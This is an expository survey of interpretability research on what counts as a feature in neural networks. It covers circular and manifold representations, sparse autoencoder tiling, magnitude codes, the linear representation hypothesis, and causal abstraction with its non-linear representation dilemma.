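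A probe trained to find a circle may produce one from points that are less neatly arranged. Engels and colleagues limited this risk by letting the probe use only the five directions along which the activations varied most. The SAE provided a better check because it was trained without day-of-the-week labels. Engels and colleagues repeated the intervention in the plane the SAE had found in layer 8 of Mistral, then subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's. The average difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the trained probe, so both interventions made the model favor the new answer. When they applied both planes to layer 6, the average was −2.32 for the SAE's plane and 0.03 for the probe's, so only the SAE's plane still worked.

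### Helices and counting curves

A circle can represent weekdays because they repeat every week. A circle with a period of 10 is not enough for ordinary numbers, because it would put 27 and 37 in the same place. A helix separates them by adding a coordinate that rises steadily with the number.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit addition on a helix of this kind. Lee and colleagues list the result among the counterexamples to the claim that all features are directions. The helix combines the number itself with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 7 tenths of a turn and 35 is at 5 tenths. Adding them gives one full turn and 2 tenths, which corresponds to 2, the last digit of 62.

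Adding a fixed number is a rotation, so one matrix can do it for every input. If both numbers vary, the network has to multiply their coordinates, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

A circle can lie in an ordinary plane even though the calculation that uses it is nonlinear. Earlier research on small networks trained only on modular arithmetic found this calculation and named it the clock algorithm.

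In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters are in the current line to predict the next line break. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and computed the average activation for each character count from 1 to 150.

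A linear probe predicted the count very well, accounting for 98.5% of its variance. But the 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance among them. Both findings can be true because a curve can twist through several dimensions while rising steadily in one direction. On a helix, for example, height alone is enough to identify a point's position along the curve. An accurate linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is one-dimensional.

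Gurnee and colleagues explain the twisting as a compromise. A single direction would not separate the 150 counts well enough, while giving each its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. On a twisting curve in a few dimensions, neighbouring counts have similar vectors and distant counts remain distinguishable.

They also intervened on the curve. In a prompt whose last line contained 42 characters, they subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another. Doing this only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse only where a line break came next.

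The shape of the curve also matters for the computation. The model represents the line width on a similar curve. Some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, rotate one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset, so the dot product between the two is large when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate. This computation would be hard to describe if the count were only a position along one direction.

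Follow-up work on open models supports part of this account. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports SAE latents that are most active at a particular position in the line and less active on either side of it. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), which includes Llama 3.1 8B, reports results that differ from Anthropic's, so the same curve may not exist in every model.

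In 2025, Alexander Modell and others published a theory of why such curves arise. It treats a feature as a range of possible values with distances between them, rather than something merely present or absent. A network can place these values on a manifold so that the length of the shortest path along it between two values reflects how closely they are related. The straight-line distance between two points may then be misleading, as the distance through the Earth would be for a journey between two cities.

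### Steering along a curve

If distances along the manifold matter, steering should work better when it follows the manifold. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, the researchers averaged the activations in layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same with the probabilities the model gave to each answer. For weekdays, these probabilities also form a loop, because most of the probability not given to the correct day goes to the days next to it.

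They first compared distances between answers in the two spaces. Then they steered the model from one answer to another, along the curve or in a straight line, and measured how far its outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs on the way.

| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying when steered along the curve | Straying when steered straight |
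|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday raised the probability of Tuesday and then Wednesday. Steering in a straight line often made the probability jump between answers that were not neighbours. Near the middle of some paths, the model gave more probability to unrelated tokens than to any possible answer.

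Part of this advantage comes from the method. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes close to the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it is unsurprising that the model names those days. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a more informative reverse experiment, in which they chose a path through normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, these activations followed the original curve fairly closely, with R² values between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight path. The fit was much weaker for ages, at 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight path.

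*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives an example where steering in a straight line reaches the intended mean but also changes the spread. A language model's predictions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for a mean of 700 produces a mean of 500 on the way, but the standard deviation becomes too large. Steering along the manifold changes the mean and keeps the standard deviation close to 100.

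Straight steering is still useful despite these results. Both of Wurgaft and colleagues' methods start and end at the same activations, so someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" can use either. The shape of the path matters for intermediate values and for steering that stops short or goes too far. Both methods also require researchers to know the possible values in advance, which is easy for weekdays but much harder for a concept such as honesty.

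### One curve, many latents

A single SAE latent cannot represent a whole curve, because each latent has one direction and a strength that cannot be negative. The SAE can still reconstruct a curve by combining latents, and many combinations would work.

Dictionaries of different sizes can exactly rebuild the seven days on the circle of weekdays. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point in the plane with at most two active at a time, and so can four latents pointing right, up, left and down. With seven latents, one for each day, only one has to be active. Counting latents would therefore give three, four or seven features for the same circle. A sparsity penalty favours the seven-latent dictionary. If the model also represents times between the days, adding more latents can reduce the error.

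*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can cover a manifold. The SAE captures the manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it. It tiles the manifold if different latents cover different parts. On synthetic data that mixed circles, spheres, spirals and other known shapes, SAEs captured the manifolds best at an intermediate level of sparsity. When too many latents could be active, several redundant ones covered the same part of a manifold, an effect the researchers call dilution.

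They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold. None of the SAEs captured the manifolds compactly, since reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. Most of the SAEs split the years between latents for the last digit, which activated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone examining only one of these latents would have little reason to suspect that it was part of a representation of time.

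Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains why SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different latents. A curve can be divided at different points, and no division is more correct than another. This is plausible for latents that belong to curves, but they did not test how much of the difference between SAEs it explains. It would not explain the latent for citations of US Supreme Court cases that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of their SAEs, unless that latent also belongs to an unknown manifold.

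Some tilings are quite stable. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for the character count, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. Similar latents appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split by line width. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. Together, the ten latents reconstructed the average activations for all 150 counts quite accurately.

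So pieces of one curve can match across dictionaries. Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten latents and the single curve as two valid descriptions of the same representation. The latents helped them discover the representation, because they had earlier used probes to look for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. The curve made the computation easier to understand. They call the extra effort of working with many separate pieces a "complexity tax".

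Researchers who start from latents must decide which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this failed to separate the groups for colours, weekdays and temperature. Latents that cover different parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. Grouping latents by which were active together and which excluded each other, after correcting for how often each was active, worked better. This method recovered known manifolds and suggested a new one, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard it as a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

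### When strength carries the value

Circles, helices and counting curves represent different values as different directions from the centre, or as different positions in a small subspace, whereas a magnitude code represents them as different magnitudes along the same direction.

Róbert Csordás and others reported such a code in 2024 in recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, updating a single vector. Networks trained to repeat a sequence stored the token at each position at a different scale, rather than giving each combination of token and position its own direction.

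A simplified version has one direction for each token and multiplies it by 1 in the first position, 0.1 in the second and 0.01 in the third. If the vectors for the tokens A and B are **a** and **b**, the sequence B, A, A becomes

**b** + 0.1**a** + 0.01**a** = **b** + 0.11**a**.

To read the sequence, the network can identify the largest component, subtract it and repeat with what remains. Lee and colleagues call this an onion representation, after its layers.

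No linear probe can detect whether the second token is A. In sequences made up only of A and B, the strength along **a** is 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01 if the second token is B, and 0.1, 0.11, 1.1 or 1.11 if it is A. The two sets of values alternate, so no single threshold separates them. The strength along **b** adds no information, because it is always 1.11 minus the strength along **a**. By contrast, a straight line can separate any one day on the circle from the other six.

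The magnitude code is therefore a more serious departure from the linear representation hypothesis than a circular feature is. It is unclear how common the code is. The smallest networks that Csordás and others studied used only this code, but larger ones also had linear representations. This suggests that the code may compensate for very limited space, but it does not establish that large language models use it.

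Centroid affinity, which Thomas Walker and others proposed in 2025, also departs from the hypothesis. It identifies features from vectors that summarize how part of the network responds around a given input, instead of from the directions of the activations. Lee and colleagues list two cases, handwritten digits in the image model DINOv2 and the token "an" in GPT-2 Large. Because such a feature depends on a component's behaviour, the same activation could have different features for different components.

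"Nonlinear" can also refer to how features combine. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a second model to predict an SAE's errors from the activity of its latents. One part of the second model added up contributions from individual latents, and another multiplied pairs of them. In this single experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model, the two parts together reduced the error by about 23%, leaving the rest unexplained. The additive part accounted for most of that reduction, and the products for only 4.5% of it.

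### Is a circle still linear?

In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah responded to the work on circular features by revising the definition he and his colleagues had given in 2022. He thought the earlier definition combined two separate claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered the second much more important and proposed using "linear" only for that claim.

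Olah's definition of linearity has two requirements. The first, composition as addition, is that the network represents several features together by adding their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, is that a stronger presence of a feature makes its vector longer without changing its meaning. A circle of days of the week can satisfy both, with the angle determining the day and the distance from the centre determining how prominent it is. Engels and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2, where a third direction tracked intensity and the circle grew with it, forming a shape that resembled a cone. They agree with Olah that their circles are linear in this sense.

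If linear features can be multidimensional, existing methods need only modest changes. A probe for "Tuesday" can still use one direction, because Tuesday has its own ray. But infinitely many rays pass through a circle, and none is special. The circle could be described as a single feature with many values or as a continuous family of one-dimensional features. Olah suspected that the second description might always be possible.

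By this standard, circles and helices amend the linear notion instead of replacing it. Bhalla and colleagues represent an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, which reduces to the original hypothesis if every manifold is a ray. They nevertheless describe the importance of distances as directly at odds with a hypothesis about directions, and Wurgaft and colleagues want researchers to look for the right geometry instead of the right direction. This shift keeps the additive structure but is a real change in practice, because an analysis of single directions can miss the order of the days of the week.

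The simple magnitude code is still a sum of vectors, but it violates Olah's second requirement because making the vector for A ten times longer moves A from the third position to the second. If language models turned out to store many features this way, he would have to give up the hypothesis even in its wider form. He wrote that without mathematical linearity it would be "back to the drawing board", since researchers would have to rethink how to interpret a network's weights.

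The wider definition is harder to refute. It only requires a feature to lie in some linear subspace, and any set of activations meets that requirement because the whole activation space is a linear subspace. Circular features were evidence against the claim that every feature is a direction, but they fit this definition. Even if the subspace has to be small, a researcher who fails to find a feature in two dimensions can try six. Smith anticipated this in a comment on his essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, where he wrote that one could probably rescue the hypothesis with "a vaguer definition of 'feature'" and that this is common.

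Requiring features to be irreducible partly limits such attempts to save the linear account. In the Othello model, a linear probe could not recover the colour of a disc, because colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Someone could combine these two facts into a two-dimensional "colour feature" and call it linear. But if the two facts are roughly independent, the feature is separable, so Engels and colleagues would count it as two one-dimensional features. The limit is loose because reducibility comes in degrees and nobody has justified a particular cutoff.

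It is also unclear how to classify related directions that don't form an obvious curve. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built directions for 32 contrasts, such as soft and hard or beautiful and ugly. If these directions were perpendicular, any three dimensions would account for about 9% of their variance. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, three dimensions accounted for over 45%. The 32 directions could be part of one multidimensional feature, or they could be many correlated one-dimensional features.

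Olah suggested using continuity to decide whether a model has a continuous representation of time or seven separate features that happen to lie in a plane. If the model represents midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, the representation is probably continuous. Engels and colleagues tested this in Mistral with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activations for early times were shifted towards the previous day and those for late times towards the next. The prediction could have failed, since most of the activations they had previously examined were clustered at the points for the seven days, with nothing in between.

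## A feature as a variable in a causal model

Causal abstraction starts from a representation's role in the computation, rather than from its form as a direction, dictionary entry or circle. A researcher proposes an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, then tests whether, for each variable in the algorithm, some part of the activations plays the same causal role. A feature is a variable in an algorithm that passes this test, and its representation in the activations can in principle have any shape.

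### Swapping a value between two inputs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z.

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm. The network might first compute S = x + y and then add z.
2. The researcher picks a place in the network that might hold S, such as a group of neurons in one layer.
3. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and replaces the activations at that place in the first run with those from the second. This swap is called an interchange intervention.

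Suppose the first input is (1, 2, 3) and the second is (4, 5, 6). Without a swap, the network outputs 6 for the first input. In the algorithm, taking S from the second input replaces 3 with 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The network passes if it also outputs 12 after the swap.

One success is weak evidence, though. Each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so an algorithm that starts by adding any two of the three numbers also predicts 12. Repeating the test with a different second input can distinguish these algorithms.

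| Algorithm | Prediction with the sum in brackets taken from (4, 5, 6) | Prediction with the sum in brackets taken from (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| (x + y) + z | 12 | 7 |
| x + (y + z) | 12 | 10 |
| (x + z) + y | 12 | 15 |

By this definition, therefore, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if and only if the two agree for every pair of inputs and every variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same condition as a training objective, so that a network learns the structure of an algorithm chosen in advance.

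Real networks seldom match an algorithm on every pair of inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, measures the match with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

### What a swap adds to a probe

Geiger and colleagues also built a small network to show that a probe can find information the network doesn't use. Its three neurons compute x + y, x + y + z and z, and the output copies the second. A probe can recover x + y perfectly from the first neuron. But after swapping that neuron's value between the two inputs, the output is still 6, because it doesn't depend on that neuron. The swap tests whether the network uses the information, which Lee and colleagues distinguish from whether a probe can find it.

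The difference also appeared in a larger model. Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used artificial sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread". A known algorithm solves this task by comparing the corresponding phrases of the two sentences and combining the results. BERT classified 88.5% of new examples correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older type of network.

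For each intermediate variable, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly and tried all one million swaps between them. They then looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. They found a sizeable group for almost every variable with BERT, and much smaller groups with the LSTM. Choosing the group after seeing the results biases the test in the network's favor, so the comparison between the two models is more informative than the size of either model's groups. They tested each variable in a separate, simplified algorithm, so they did not show that BERT carries out the whole algorithm at once.

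One of the variables was the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as whether they are the same. Probes detected this relation at nearly every location tested, so a researcher relying on them would have concluded that the feature was almost everywhere. But swaps had the predicted effect at only a few locations, and worked best at the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object.

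The researcher must supply the algorithm that the method tests. If a swap fails, the network may work differently from that algorithm, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong place. A successful swap does not rule out other algorithms. Méloux and others showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several subspaces of it.

### Learning what to swap

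A variable may be spread over neurons that also encode something else. Suppose two neurons store S = x + y along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and z along (−0.8, 0.6), and the rest of the network adds S and z. The input (1, 2, 3) gives the activation (−0.6, 4.2), and (4, 5, 6) gives (0.6, 10.8). Replacing the first neuron's value on the first input with its value on the second changes the output from 6 to 5.76. Replacing only the second neuron's value changes it to 15.24. Replacing only the component along (0.6, 0.8) gives the activation (3, 9) and an output of 12, which is the sum of S from the second input (9) and z from the first (3).

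Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others developed after the 2021 paper, learns which component to swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes it using an alignment map φ, an invertible function that gives each activation new coordinates. The researcher decides beforehand how many coordinates to assign to each variable. For each pair of inputs, the procedure applies φ to both activations, swaps the coordinates assigned to the variable, applies φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts φ, but not the network, to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's.

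In the original version, φ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Each variable therefore gets its own linear subspace, perpendicular to the others. The subspace can have several dimensions, so this version can find weekdays arranged in a circle as well as a single direction.

The risk in learning the map φ is that it can supply structure that the network lacks. For example, the network with an unused neuron for x + y has activations (3, 6, 3) for the input (1, 2, 3) and (9, 15, 6) for (4, 5, 6). Suppose φ keeps the first and third neurons and subtracts the first from the second. The coordinates are then (3, 3, 3) and (9, 6, 6). Replacing the first input's first coordinate with the second input's gives (9, 3, 3). Inverting φ adds the first coordinate back to the second, which sets the second neuron to 12, so the network outputs 12.

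This works for every pair of inputs, and swapping the second coordinate replaces z in the same way. The network passes the whole test for (x + y) + z, although it adds all three numbers in one step and ignores the neuron that holds x + y. The map copies information from a neuron that the network does not use into the one that it does. No rotation can achieve this with these weights. However, doubling the weights into the two unused neurons makes a suitable rotation possible without changing the network's answers.

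Researchers have argued about a related problem in real models. According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and others warned in 2024 of "interpretability illusions", in which changing a subspace affects the output by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the feature. Wu and others replied that the illusions might be artefacts of how one evaluates the method, and that they depend on the definition of causation.

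### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm is then a causal abstraction of any network, as long as swaps use only values that the network can itself produce and five assumptions hold:

- One could list all possible inputs one by one, as with texts of finite length.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
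- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads the network to give it.
- The network is big enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and to leave one neuron per layer free.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, if their weights are random and rounding is ignored. They also tried 1.28 million inputs on a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though apparently not often.

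The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than inputs. This means φ can map activations to new coordinates that each identify the whole input on their own. For the input (1, 2, 3), one coordinate might be a code number for "1, 2, 3", and another a different code number for the same input. Any variable of any algorithm can then be computed from any single coordinate.

Swapping a coordinate produces a combination that no single input produces, such as a code for (4, 0, 9) next to a code for (1, 2, 3). The map φ⁻¹ has to turn this combination into some activation, and the definition does not restrict which one. Choosing an activation for which the network answers 7 makes it fit (x + y) + z, while choosing one for which it answers 10 makes it fit x + (y + z). Such activations exist by the third assumption, and because small changes to an activation do not change the answer, there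 are always enough of them to keep φ invertible.

So φ⁻¹ works as a lookup table, and writing it requires complete knowledge of both the network and the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find it or that it would work on inputs outside the training data.

### High scores from untrained networks

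Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether maps of this kind can be learned. They used RevNets, neural networks that can be run backwards, for the non-linear maps and varied the number of layers.

In the first task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output "true" if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. With a 10-layer RevNet as the map, this algorithm fitted all three layers of the network almost perfectly. With linear maps, it fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which on its own might suggest that the network had merged the two equalities by the third layer. The most complex maps even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

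The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to pick the right name. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in untrained models of every size. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before, perhaps because training made their activations more alike.

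These scores do not show that the algorithm is strictly an abstraction of an untrained model. If both runs use the same input, the swap changes nothing, because φ⁻¹ undoes φ, so the model gives its ordinary answer, which is often wrong if it cannot do the task. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the network solves the task, but a test on pairs of different inputs does not reveal these wrong answers. The experiment is therefore best read as a warning that the accuracy score can be perfect even when the network's ordinary answers rule out the algorithm.

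A flexible map did not always succeed. In the first task, a third algorithm copies the first vector into its intermediate variable, and its accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. The RevNet could not fit the training data when trained on 1.28 million examples, but it fitted over 99% of them when trained on 1,000. It apparently lacked the capacity for a lookup table covering the larger set. Limiting the map's size can thus rule out some algorithms, but the result then depends on the size of the RevNet as well as on the network under study.

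### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. The theorem does not apply to linear maps, and some evidence suggests that they better distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that has not. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the 8-layer RevNet fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance, which began to improve only after about 3,000 training steps.

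Sutter and colleagues say this makes them lean towards the linear representation hypothesis in this case, but that they cannot formally justify the intuition. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Even a linear map can contribute too much, as the example of the unused neuron shows.

Between these extremes, one could report how complicated a map has to be to fit the model. Maps with one or two layers fitted the Pythia model perfectly, but only later in training. This suggests that training made the variable easier to extract, which is a finding about the model even though no number of layers marks the point at which the model starts to represent the variable.

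Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a sufficiently powerful probe can memorize the answers instead of finding them in the activations. They proposed testing probes on random labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring how short a description of the probe and its errors can be. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the argument. They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps may miss features that the network uses, but without that restriction there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

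### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Another reply is to require that the map generalize, since a lookup table should fail on inputs that are not in it. Sutter and colleagues support this with a further experiment on the sentences about Juana and Kristi. Accuracy was low when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in the training sentences. The variable that distinguishes ABAB from ABBA should not depend on the names, so the map had evidently not isolated it.

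But their main results also came from test examples outside the training data, and the maps for untrained models still passed. Testing on new names exposed the problem, which new sentences alone had not done. Choosing the right test therefore requires deciding what the variable should be independent of.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalize because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They borrow a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with three levels of causal question:

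- **Association:** do certain activations go together with refusal by a chatbot?
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- **Counterfactual:** would the chatbot have refused this particular harmful request if those activations had been different?

A successful intervention shows that changing the activations affects refusal under the conditions tested. Refusal may still have other mechanisms, and the effect may not extend to new ways of tricking the chatbot into complying.

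Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they want to measure, which interventions would measure it, and which rival explanations the evidence cannot distinguish. They call a group of such explanations an equivalence class. In the addition example, the swap with (4, 5, 6) leaves three algorithms in the same class, and the swap with (4, 0, 9) separates them. But if φ can be any invertible function, the theorem implies that all three are in the same class again, because each algorithm can have its own map that fits every swap at once. More swaps would therefore not separate the algorithms.

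Separating rival interpretations requires additional assumptions or more varied data. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns from pairs of texts in which some concepts have changed. Under its assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, it cannot recover either one separately. Swap experiments have the same limitation. If every happy text is about holidays, exchanging "sentiment" between two texts may actually exchange the topic, and the experiment could still produce a perfect score.

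This makes generalization a better test than accuracy on similar examples, but the map still needs restrictions. Many maps can fit a finite set of new inputs, including a lookup table extended to cover them.

### The return of form

The remaining reply is to choose the map based on a theory of how networks encode information. φ should be a rotation if features lie in linear subspaces, and it should leave the activations unchanged if each variable has its own neurons, as the earliest versions of the method roughly assumed. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case and using linear maps where there is reason to believe the features of interest are linear.

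Testing a definition by causal role thus requires an assumption about the feature's form. The assumption matters most for features whose form is in dispute. A rotation can isolate the weekday circle, but not the second token in the magnitude code of recurrent networks, where only scale marks a token's position. Linear alignment search would miss the variable for the second token, even though the network uses it to repeat the sequence. A flexible enough map would find the variable, but it might also find one in a network that had learned nothing.

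Alignment search cannot easily supply the missing theory either. If a researcher allows only linear maps, every feature the search finds will be linear, so its successes cannot show that networks tend to represent features linearly. Comparing different types of map is more informative, as in the Pythia experiment, but the researcher must still decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. The wider literature offers little help with that decision. Lee and colleagues list more than 30 papers that assume the linear representation hypothesis to justify a method. They list only one, the work on how often words appear together in training data, that investigates empirically when the hypothesis holds.

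Independent knowledge of the computation can sometimes justify a particular map. The rules of Othello give a reason to look for "mine" and "yours", and the arithmetic of weekdays gives a reason to look for a circle. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their claims in causal terms, but their own definition of a feature is geometric and assumes no such knowledge. They define a feature as any subspace of the activations after a possibly learned change of coordinates, and they leave it to further evidence whether that subspace means anything.

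## Definitions by role rather than by form

Alignment search can only find features of the form that its map allows. Some researchers avoid committing to a form by defining a feature by what it does in the network. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes a feature as "a unit of data that is useful for future computations". Such a unit may concern the input (an apple), an intermediate result (food combined with hunger) or the output (reaching out an arm). One layer may contain all three, so a researcher who interprets every feature by the inputs that activate it will probably misread some.

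Counting features by role can give a different number from counting them by content. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that multiplies the previous word's vector by a matrix A and adds the result to the current word's vector. If **v** is the direction for toxic language, A**v** indicates that the previous word was toxic. Both directions represent toxicity, but later layers may use them for different purposes. The example is speculative, but it could explain why the best vector for detecting a behaviour is sometimes poor for steering it.

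### Primitives of the network's algorithm

The most ambitious definition by role is that features are the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, the basic quantities from which it computes everything else. The idea comes from an analogy with reverse-engineering software. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, points out that someone who reverse-engineers a program has no variable names and must first work out how the computer's memory divides into variables. Interpretability researchers likewise have to work out how a network's activations divide into features.

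A weakness of the analogy is that a trained network, unlike most compiled programs, has no source code in which a programmer defined the variables. There may also be no single algorithm to recover.

Small networks trained on modular addition are probably the best place to look for primitives. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number. If the divisor is 59, for example, the answer for 50 and 20 is 11. The network represents each number as points on a few circles, passes these points through a layer of ReLU neurons, and scores every possible answer c. Researchers have given three descriptions of what that layer computes.

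In 2023 Neel Nanda and others concluded that it multiplies sines and cosines of the two inputs, as in the clock algorithm. They had identified the quantities that enter and leave the layer, but they confirmed the multiplication by trying every input, without explaining how the neurons perform it. A later hypothesis was that the neurons approximate squares with straight pieces, because a product is a difference between two squares:

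xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a third description, for a slightly different network. The layer in this network receives the average of the two inputs' points on each circle. If those points lie at the angles ka and kb, where k sets how fast the numbers go around the circle, their average lies at the angle k(a + b)/2 or directly opposite. Doubling the angle gives k(a + b) in both cases.

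Yip and colleagues explain the doubling as numerical integration, in which one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Apart from a factor that is the same for all neurons, a neuron with phase φ (the angle that sets which inputs activate it) adds ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) to the score for the answer c. If the phases are spread over the whole circle, the total approximates

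∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. This is largest when c is the right answer. For that answer, 16 evenly spaced neurons already come within about 4% of the exact value.

In Yip and colleagues' main network, 512 neurons together handle four circles. When they tried all inputs, the average error was between 3% and 5%, depending on the circle. From the weights alone, they could only guarantee that the errors were below limits of 48% to 70%. They trained another 150 networks and found numerical integration in most of them.

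These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different networks and partly because integration explains how a layer can double an angle. But they imply different primitives. The layer works with eight quantities if it is described as doubling angles (a sine and a cosine for each of four circles), and with 512 rectangles if it is described as integrating.

Yip and colleagues judge an explanation by how much computation it takes to verify. By this standard, trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs provides no understanding of the layer, while the integral provides a partial understanding. The formula for angle doubling accounts for 86% of the variance in the network's scores, but the formula that Nanda and others had proposed for their own network accounts for 98%. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker signals at twice each neuron's main frequency,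 which help when the main signal nearly vanishes. If primitives are this hard to identify in a network that only adds two numbers, the definition is currently of little practical use for language models.

### Two properties or four objects

On a more permissive view, features lie on a spectrum. At one end, each feature is a single memorized case, as one would get by trying every input. At the other end are true primitives. In between, features divide the inputs into classes, and the network treats all the inputs in a class alike, much as a mathematician proves a theorem case by case.

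Suppose a model has to name the object in an image, which is always a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. One layer represents colour along one direction (red at 1, blue at −1) and shape along a perpendicular one (cube at 1, egg at −1), and the next layer combines the two. The obvious description of the earlier layer has two features, colour and shape. The four kinds of object also lie at the corners of a square, so one can equally describe the layer with four features, one for each kind.

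An SAE would favour latents for the four objects, for the same reason that it would favour a single latent for "blue square". Its activations cannot be negative, so it would also need four latents to represent the properties (red, blue, cube and egg). The two dictionaries are the same size, but the one for objects needs only one active latent at a time instead of two.

The layer may also store details that help a little, such as whether the object is furry or translucent. If there are only twenty images, an SAE with twenty latents could rebuild each image's activation perfectly by using one latent per image. As researchers enlarge the SAE, its latents might therefore represent properties at first, then objects, and finally single images.

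Each of these descriptions can be useful. If the model behaves the same way on all blue eggs, a researcher can test four cases instead of every image. For facts that follow no rule, such as celebrities' birthdays, a researcher may find only memorized items. But the descriptions can lead to different predictions about new inputs. For example, the network might still represent the shape of a green cube correctly, which one would expect from the two properties but not from a list of four objects.

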